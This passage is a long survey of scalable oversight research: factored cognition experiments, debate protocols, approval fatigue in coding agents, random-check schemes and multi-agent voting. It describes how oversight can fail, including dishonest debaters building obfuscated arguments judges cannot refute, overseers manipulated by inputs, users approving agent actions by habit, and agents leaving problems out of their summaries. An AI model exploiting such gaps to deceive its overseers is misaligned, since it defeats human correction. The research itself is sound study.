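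Ought describes the general pattern in terms of probability. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the whole review. Then *P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, so someone who has seen only the quotation should think the claim is probably true. But *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1, so someone who has read the whole review should think it is very unlikely to be true. A judge who sees only the quotation can therefore reason perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

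The expert arguing against the claim had read the whole review and knew what was wrong, but had trouble showing it to the judge. The expert could quote only 200 characters from a review that might run to 5,000, and the evidence about the characters' ages was scattered. A person could explain the problem in one sentence, and Ought suggests allowing such explanations in future, supported by quotations. But the judge would then have a new claim to check, and the tree would need another level.

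An expert who has to support a true claim with short quotations may also have nothing suitable to quote. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. One review in the study described the small humiliations a woman suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but a reader can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence.

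The researchers examined the errors in the results for the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They counted nine false claims that the method accepted, although the published precision implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. The method also rejected 12 true claims. The evidence was ambiguous or indirect for six of these, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the rejections.

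WearWrite's watch user knew the subject and could often supply missing context from memory, but someone who knows neither the text nor the subject may not realise that anything is missing.

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) drew alignment researchers' attention to the results. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, asked in a comment whether this was Ought's final update, because the results did not seem very conclusive. In 2022, Ought said that when an experiment failed, its researchers often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or they had picked the wrong kind of task. By then it had turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant, partly because real users gave it a clearer idea of which tasks mattered.

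### Do real organisations settle the question?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks nobody needed an experiment to know how Relay would go. In a deliberately one-sided and rather rude attack on factored cognition, he describes Ought's tree of questions as an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders say that the workers, unlike bureaucrats, would only be trying to help, but Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. He thinks bureaucracies work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work into parts that fit together again.

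Wentworth also considers pairs of people who each have half of what a job requires, such as a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one than the two together. He argues that people haven't solved this problem despite having had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to do so. WearWrite's watch user and workers are a similar pair, and the seizure study in the paper's "Related Work" section is the sort of result he would predict.

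An obvious objection is that companies achieve things no individual could by dividing the work. Wentworth agrees that some problems can be split, as assembly lines show. But a hundred people can always do at least as much in a month as one person, if only by letting one of them do the whole job. Factored cognition requires them to succeed when each does only a small, simple part. To make AI safe this way, people would also need to be able to split nearly every problem that came up. A single problem that they can't split without missing something crucial might ruin the result.

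An engineer in the discussion gives the design of complex devices as a good example of such a problem. The best way to fix a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, and the best way to fix a chip was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could design the device because they constantly explained things to each other, until each understood much of what the others knew. The engineer thinks a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely.

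Wentworth's requirement seems too strict if people only have to judge the work. An AI system could design the whole device, and people would need to find its serious mistakes piece by piece. That was one of Ought's reasons for switching to evaluation. But evaluation only helps if the mistakes are visible in the pieces, and with the film reviews some were not.

Wentworth also worries about persuasive errors. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores their question and instead argues impressively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the next person up is convinced, they pass the message on, and the person above them may do the same. People at every level choose among the messages they receive, so the most convincing ones get passed up whether or not they are true. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In Ought's thought experiment, everyone has 100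 assistants, so three levels contain just over a million people. If one in 10,000 produced such a message, about a hundred messages like this would be competing for attention.

### Copies of one person

Wei Dai objects that human organisations have two problems a tree of AI systems might not share. Their members have different interests, even when they consciously want to help, and their labour is expensive. Copies of one person would all want the same thing, and developers could add as many coordinators as they liked. Dai points out that economists usually attribute organisations' inefficiency to conflicting interests, and that most of the inefficiency in their models would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

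Wentworth replies that people who share goals still have to find out who needs what, which work was useful and where a mistake came from. He has worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the company to succeed and weren't competing for credit, but they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant describes a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where everyone trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating what was safe. They solved this by charging each housemate for the risk they took. Nobody was trying to cheat, but the price was still useful because it helped people see how much risk their plans would impose on the others.

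Wentworth doubts that using cheap labour to add more coordinators would fix the problem. If coordinators were that useful, he would expect organisations to spend much more of their budgets on them, though he admits that managers may hire too few because they don't want rivals. Dai asks why shared goals and unlimited free labour together wouldn't be enough. He is also sceptical of the tree, but his main objection is that Wentworth is too confident in dismissing it on the evidence of human organisations.

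Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks AI workers would have a further advantage. An organisation has to train every new employee in its procedures, while developers who use one model for every role can work out a very elaborate procedure once and give it to all the copies. Wentworth accepts this, but says that if so much depends on such procedures, testing them on people should be a high priority. He is less impressed by Shah's other argument, that amplification could approximate an organisation of 2<sup>100</sup> members, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

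Before anyone played Relay, Shah predicted that it would go badly on hard puzzles. For a puzzle that might take one person five hours, he expected the relay to be at least 50 times slower, which means at least 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, though he thought the fifth player might ignore everyone's notes and find the answer. A Relay player told Wentworth that this did happen, but "Prize Strings" shows that players sometimes built on each other's work. Relay's poor results can't settle the argument, since Shah and Wentworth both expected them.

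Ought's experiments support Wentworth on one part of the dispute. The volunteers lost track of the problem, passed on a bug and misread quotations. Conflicting interests can't explain much of that, because the volunteers had little reason to work against each other, apart from the experts whose job was to mislead. The experiments provide little evidence on Dai's other point, because labour was scarce throughout. Relay's problems averaged 72 minutes of work each, and Mosaic's sessions ended after an hour.

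Copies would also tend to share misunderstandings, a weakness that neither of them discusses much. In the film-review study, the most accurate setting relied on the most doubtful judge in a group that disagreed widely. Identical judges would disagree less, and if one of them pictured teenagers when reading about "rich kids", the rest probably would too. Asking more copies would catch careless slips but not a shared misunderstanding.

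A better test of Shah's idea would give the same small team a procedure and enough time to get good at it. Ought had started running Relay with regular teams for a similar reason, but it ended the project without publishing separate results for them.

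## What can an overseer catch through a narrow interface?

WearWrite's users saw little of their documents because a watch has a small screen, but they could read everything properly at a desk later. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, has suggested keeping an overseer's view narrow permanently, for security. An overseer who can read anything might read something that manipulates them, so widening the view would bring back that danger.

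### Two words at a time

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, noticed that people discussing amplification had two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer, such as Ought's fifteen-minute worker, has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set, including both the question they are asked and the answers to their subquestions. They can still pass longer material on to others without looking at it.

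The limit is meant to keep out any input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, that could turn an overseer against the system's purpose. An overseer affected this way could pass the input to others, and a larger tree has more people who might come across it. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, developers can try to verify in advance that none of them has this effect.

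Christiano guesses that 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs would probably be safe and 10<sup>30</sup> probably wouldn't. Since *n* bits can distinguish 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs, these figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two words give 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs, and seven give 10<sup>28</sup>, close to the larger figure.

At one input per second, going through 10<sup>8</sup> inputs would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, which a team could manage. Going through 10<sup>30</sup> would take about two trillion times the age of the universe, so developers would need some way to verify inputs without looking at each one.

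WearWrite's interface was far wider than this. It treated insertions shorter than 60 characters as too minor to send to the watch, but a 60-character edit can take about 10<sup>86</sup> forms, counting only lower-case letters and spaces. Ought's limit of 400 characters is also far above Christiano's range. Both projects are therefore evidence about high-bandwidth overseers, even though their participants felt they had too little information.

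### Replacing the overseer with a lookup table

Saunders points out that if the set of inputs is finite, developers could replace a low-bandwidth overseer with a lookup table by asking a person once what they would do with each input and recording the answers. This works because each overseer in the tree carries nothing over from one input to the next. So anyone who doubts that a very large number of table lookups could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

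This doesn't prove that the proposal fails. A computer processor can also produce very complicated results by combining huge numbers of tiny, fixed operations, but somebody has to write the program. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps. An AI system trained this way would learn those steps, so it wouldn't really learn to reason from people.

Overseers working through a narrow interface mainly lose the knowledge that people can use only when they see the whole task. A translator who reads a full sentence draws on a feel for both languages that they couldn't write down as rules for pairs of words. Christiano accepts that low-bandwidth overseers would translate worse than a person does, but thinks they could work out how to use human translators safely.

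Christiano is more hopeful about recognising images. In a game he played three times, two debaters disagreed about what a picture showed. One might say it was a cat because it had pointy ears, then defend the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at a 60-degree angle. If the disagreement narrowed to a single pixel, the judge could look at it. He thinks the honest player can win quite easily. But this is a very roundabout way to recognise a cat, and most of the work is knowing which smaller claims to make.

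The way overseers split a question can also make the result unsafe. Saunders's example is "What action does the user want me to take?" An overseer might naturally split this into what the user's values are and which action is best according to those values. The person answering the second question would then optimise for the first person's rough description, and might choose something the user would hate. A high-bandwidth overseer with common sense might notice this when the answer came back, whereas designers of a low-bandwidth system would have to anticipate it.

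Poor results from experiments like Ought's are evidence against both kinds of overseer, because someone who fails with 400 characters is unlikely to succeed with two words. Good results would support the low-bandwidth proposal only if people could also split those 400-character tasks much further.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Checking small pieces can fail even if no input corrupts anyone. The clearest example comes from debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers. They split their claims into smaller ones and follow a disputed branch until they reach something a human judge can decide. The judge can settle a very long argument by looking at one small piece, provided the honest debater can lead them to a piece that is wrong.

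Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested this with human debaters and judges. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating. If a debater used an ambiguous phrase, for instance, the opponent could later question a copy of that debater who didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute. But they found no remedy for the obfuscated arguments problem, where a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the error is.

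Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater says it has no factors, splits the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. One of these claims must be false. An honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, but nobody knows how to do that. A debater who guesses each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up in the right range after ten rounds.

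The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a correct proof, claiming that it contains a mistake they can't locate. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a step that looks fine and an opponent who insists that something else is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a mistake in the proof would be easier to find than a factor. They had more difficulty with physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

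In their recipe, the debater finds a claim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest person would say, and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater assumes it is true and repeats the process. After ten such claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand (0.5<sup>10</sup>) if they are independent, so the debater almost certainly has some false claims that help argue for the wrong answer, without knowing which they are.

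Requiring short arguments would not solve the problem, since honest arguments can be long too. Two honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims each when they were less than half written. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws, so it must be either fairly short or robust enough that a few wrong steps don't affect the conclusion. They think the arguments behind many important decisions don't meet this condition, and that amplification may face the same limit. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

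In Ought's film-review study, each judge saw only one step, and judges were often misled because important evidence was missing. Here the debaters can inspect the whole argument and still can't find the mistake, so more context might not help them.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The protocol works roughly as follows:

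1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim. Alice earns points if Bob's new figures conflict with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.
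5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice is scored on whether Bob's figure was wrong in the direction she named.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low, and a person then judges whether that part is true. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she no longer benefits from obfuscation.

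Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find figures that leave Alice almost nothing to gain by lying, on average, and that when each split has few parts, he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

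Alice must also be able to win when she tells the truth, which requires stronger assumptions. She has to know the right answer to every smaller claim that comes up, and her argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability *ρε* of being wrong, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

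For example, suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. If 50 of the favourable studies, chosen at random, turn out to be worthless and are counted against the drug, the majority disappears. Each favourable study had a 25% chance of being overturned, and the conclusion was certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. In a ten-step proof with one randomly placed error, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so *ρ* is 10.

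The difference grows quickly with depth. An honest Alice can count on an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the depth of the argument. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4, but only 1/10,000 if *ρ* is 10. Developers would need many more debates to detect the smaller reward.

Alice loses if she has only an unstable argument for a true claim, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original paper's definition of stability that had affected its main theorem.

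Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the work. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's view of how serious the problem is, because the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. This seems fair, since she had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects either kind if it is unstable. The protocol helps when Alice can find another argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but nobody knows how often she can.

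In the same discussion, Irving says that Alice and Bob must be similar models, since a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. He also accepts that consistent bias in the human judges could break the method.

It isn't yet clear whether AI models can learn to play this game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages, with a larger model as the judge instead of a human. The estimators didn't get reliably better, and the provers often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the larger one. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The models were small and the debates were too shallow to test obfuscation, so the experiment mostly shows that good incentives alone aren't enough for a weak model to learn to play well.

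### What users of AI agents approve

All of these methods rely on people looking carefully at the pieces they are given. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some evidence on whether they do. In its original default mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

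The 97% figure fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user refuses 30, the user may have caught all 10 or none. WearWrite's 96% acceptance rate has the same problem.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% by a user's 750th session, and that experienced users interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

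Together, these figures suggest that many people move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and people who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session. The figures don't show how many interruptions were necessary or how many mistakes went unnoticed.

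Anthropic has now made auto mode the default on several plans. This mode lets the agent work for longer without asking, and Anthropic says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic benefits when people use its agents more, so an outside comparison would be useful. The result is plausible, though, because a reviewer who approves almost everything out of habit is easy to match.

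People who stop approving individual steps depend more on what the agent tells them afterwards. A wider interface wouldn't help them if the agent left out a problem. "The sales file was missing, so I used last year's figures" fits easily on a watch, but the agent has to include it. WearWrite's workers often raised problems themselves by asking the watch user questions. An overseer who relies on an agent's summary needs the agent to raise problems too, or needs another way to check the work.

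### Random checks by people who make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a way to catch errors through a narrow interface while allowing for human mistakes. In their main example, an AI model claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker called Lee can't be in two sessions at once. They then pick a requirement at random, ask the model for the relevant entries, and compare those entries with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the organiser rejects the schedule.

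Suppose there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one. A randomly chosen requirement has at least a 1/*J* chance of being a broken one, regardless of the model's output. If the organiser does each check correctly with probability *c*, the chance that a bad schedule passes one check is at most 1 − *c*/*J*. The chance that it passes all *n* checks is at most (1 − *c*/*J*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The organiser continues until this bound falls below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%.

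More checks make it less likely that a bad schedule gets through, but each one is also another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. With 100 requirements and a limit of 5%, the formulas of Zhang and colleagues give these results for a model that always supplies the right entries:

| Checks the organiser does correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
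| 90% | 332 | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 299 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 299 | 97% |

The last column is a worst case, since a mistake doesn't always lead to a rejection. Still, few people could compare 300 pairs of times accurately enough to give a useful guarantee. Someone who stopped after 20 checks and got 90% of them right would catch a single conflict only about 17% of the time.

The organiser would do better here to go through the complete list twice, which takes 200 checks, than to check at random. If they have a 10% chance of overlooking a conflict on each pass and the passes are independent, they have only a 1% chance of missing it twice. Random checks are more useful when each one can reveal an error anywhere in the work.

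Some mathematical tasks have checks like this. To test whether a model has correctly multiplied two large tables of numbers, a person can do a short calculation using random numbers. Each such check exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with doing the whole multiplication by hand. The five checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for the full calculation, and a correct result has at least a 91% chance of passing them.

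But they chose the figures for how hard each task is for a person. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also meet their 5% limit. They tested no human reviewers, so we don't know whether splitting up the work makes people accurate enough to justify the extra steps.

In simulations, one AI model questioned another, but without the proposed random checks or stopping rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a smaller Claude model accepted 15% of a larger one's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones unchanged. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Asking questions evidently doesn't help much if the questioner can't judge the replies. The random checks are meant to avoid this by giving a false claim a known chance of failing, but someone first has to find a suitable check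 for the task.

### Experts who can only rule things out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers overseers who see the whole question but understand only one part of the subject. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to say that it isn't a heart condition. The paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many such judgments, even if nobody knows the right answers.

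The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the researchers ask one randomly chosen specialist whether the answer is theirs. If the specialist says no, the researchers rule out that option. They then count how often the AI system avoided the ruled-out option.

If there are *K* options and the system avoids the ruled-out one in a share *s* of cases, its estimated accuracy is (*K* − 1)*s* − (*K* − 2). With four options and a share of 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A system that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the ruled-out option in a third of those cases, or 10% of the time overall, so it avoids that option 90% of the time.

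Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the answer, so the method needs more judgments. In this example, it takes about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 known answers. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it takes about 7,100.

The specialists' mistakes also matter more when there are more options. If they wrongly ruled out the system's correct answer in 1% of cases, the estimate would fall by 3 percentage points with four options and by 15 with sixteen.

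Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts and Japanese financial reports, among other material. For the medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an estimated accuracy of 69%, close to the 70% estimated from known answers. For the original set of financial reports, with 16 industries and few examples, the estimates were 11% and 19%, and the lower one was very uncertain. Combining rejections with some known answers usually gave steadier estimates. The researchers generated the rejections from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the tests support the mathematics but don't measure how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out a heart condition.

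The method also measures average accuracy over many questions. It can show that a system is right about 70% of the time, which helps developers compare systems or train better ones, but it can't show whether a particular diagnosis is correct. An overseer who has to approve one important action needs a different kind of check.

Yin and colleagues suggest extending the idea to open-ended work such as finding a software bug, by asking the engineer responsible for each component whether the bug could be there. This would work well for a bug within one component. But two components can each work as their engineers intended and still fail together, for instance if one sends distances in miles and the other expects kilometres. Both engineers might then honestly rule out their own component.

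## Do the findings hold when the workers are AI models?

Crowd workers get bored, skip difficult parts and leave after 15 minutes. Language models don't get bored, and developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But like crowd workers, models make mistakes and have to work from whatever part of the task they are given.

### Summarising a book for people who haven't read it

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried the idea behind amplification on ordinary text. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels, using judgments from people who hadn't read them:

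1. A program cuts the book into sections short enough for the model to read.
2. The model summarises each section.
3. The model summarises groups of these summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book.
4. People compare different summaries of the same piece, either a section of the book or a group of shorter summaries. The researchers train the model to write the kind that people prefer.

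People who had read the books then scored the finished summaries out of seven. About 5% of the summaries got a six, roughly the average for summaries written by humans, and about 15% got a five. Many of the summaries read more like a list of events than an account of a story.

This is hard to prevent by judging one piece at a time. Suppose a character hides a letter in chapter two and the letter decides the ending. A summary of chapter two can omit the letter and still look fine to someone who has read only that chapter.

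Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into sections, but a person who has ten minutes to judge a summary of the novel still needs it split.

### Answering subquestions separately

Splitting a task may also help people see how a model reached its answer. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, but that reasoning may have little effect on the answer. Researchers can test this by inserting a mistake into one step of the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

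Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used tests like this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. In one version, the model reasoned through a question in a single pass. In another, it split the question into subquestions, answered each in a fresh context, and combined the answers. Using separate contexts made the stated reasoning more faithful, meaning that the final answer depended on it more, but the model got somewhat fewer questions right.

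Both effects probably occur because each copy sees only a subquestion. It can't slant its answer towards a conclusion it has already reached about the main question. It also can't use the main question to work out what an ambiguous subquestion means.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out all the moves usually managed five or six disks but failed completely as the number grew.

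Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate worker, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, which was a small and cheap model even then. The worker saw a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next worker. Each move went through three checks:

1. Several copies answer independently.
2. The system throws away any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).
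3. The system keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. In the full run, *k* was 3.

Answers with either fault were discarded, even when a program could have repaired the formatting, because both faults tended to appear when a model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

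The system made every move correctly.

### Why a small lead is enough

Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *n* wrong votes, it contains *n* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*<sup>*n*+*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a series that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*+*k*</sup>.

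The first series is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second, whatever *n* is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins the vote, and they correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>). All *s* steps have to be right, so the chance of finishing the task is

*P*(success) = [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>−*s*</sup>

For workers who are right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results over 1,048,575 steps:

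| Lead required (*k*) | Odds of getting one step right | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four increases the average number of votes per step from 3.1 to 4.1 and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than these imaginary workers. If it was wrong once in 1,000 answers, a lead of three would give it a 99.9% chance of success.

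Voting is affordable only if the steps are small. A worker with 99% accuracy on each move would get a list of 1,000 moves entirely right only 0.004% of the time, so the votes would almost never include two correct lists. By Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, the job would cost more than 10,000 times as much as it would with small steps.

### What the voting relies on

Voting removes mistakes only if different copies make different ones. Suppose at one of the million steps the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, so the whole task has at most a 23% chance of success. Requiring a lead of four lowers that to 16%, because more votes make the more common answer more likely to win.

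The puzzle had some milder cases, including one step that needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also checked what would have happened if they had repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. They found that more steps would have started with two wrong votes than if the errors were independent. Discarding those answers reduced the number of such steps, and the remaining errors were too rare to win a vote, though they might be common enough on a less uniform task.

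Every prompt also included a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so each worker only had to apply a known rule to one position. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. As in the 2018 amplification experiments, the way of splitting the task was correct from the start.

Each step also had one right answer, so votes were easy to count, but two good introductions to a research paper will almost never match word for word. A model could judge whether two texts are equivalent, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest for other tasks, but its judgments would also have to be reliable.

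They have started on the harder problem of letting models choose how to divide a task. In a preliminary version, some copies propose divisions, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest pieces. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication is easy to divide, which is why Ought also uses it as an example. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or would take too much work to divide.

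### One agent or a team?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running a program. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams a coordinator assigned the work, in others the agents talked to each other, and in one kind the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget.

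| Task | Success of one agent | Success of the best team | Relative change, best and worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% and +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% and −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% and −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% and −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% and −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% and −70% |

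On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied a lot between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and a coordinator could combine what they found. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting needed doing. The messages between agents used up effort that a single agent could have spent on the task.

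Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because their statistical model explains less than 40% of the variation in performance, the office tasks in the table are an exception, and the AI models date from 2025.

### The comparison WearWrite lacked

Nobody tested what a single freelancer could do with the 36 hours that WearWrite's crowd had. Research on AI teams often has the same gap, because it compares a team of five with one agent answering once, though the team uses several times as much computation. A fairer comparison is self-consistency, in which the same model answers several times and the most common answer is taken as the result.

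Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how much a team's apparent advantage depends on the baseline it is compared with. In one set of experiments, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, and teams of five that debated the question were right 71.5% of the time. But counting the five agents' answers from before the debate as votes gave 74.7%, so the debate made the group less accurate. Across nine published studies, including that of Kim and colleagues, teams scored about four percentage points below baselines that had several attempts or a matched budget.

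In most of these teams, every member saw the same question and then discussed it, so the results are weak evidence about dividing up a task that no member can see in full. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried a puzzle in which each agent had different evidence. With one freely downloadable model, the team did worse than random guessing among the four options, even though its members had all the evidence between them.

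### Handing over or carrying on

Some theorists have proved that one agent should always do at least as well as a team with the same information. Others have proved that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) argues that both can be right because they make different assumptions. The first group assumes that an agent uses a long record as well as a short one. In practice, models often make more mistakes as the record grows. A fresh agent avoids this, but the previous agent's summary of the work leaves something out.

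Their example is an agent checking a ledger, one transaction per step. The chance of a mistake starts at about 1%, reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Suppose instead that a new agent takes over every five transactions, and each handover has a 2% chance of ruining the job. With these figures, their formulas give the following chances of a perfect ledger:

| Transactions | One agent throughout | A new agent every five |
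|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

If each handover had about a 10% chance of ruining the job, the relay would succeed 56% of the time with 20 transactions, slightly less often than a single agent.

Anchan and Sen also tested a real model on such a task. They measured how its accuracy fell and how much was lost in handovers, and predicted that a relay of agents would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 steps. The relay did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test shorter ledgers, so we don't know if a single agent would have done better on those.

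This gives a plausible reason why Ought's relay of programmers struggled while the Hanoi workers didn't. The position of 20 disks fits in a line or two and contains everything the next worker needs. But a programmer who inherits a half-finished program and ten pages of notes can't tell from them which earlier ideas were good.

### Where to make the cut

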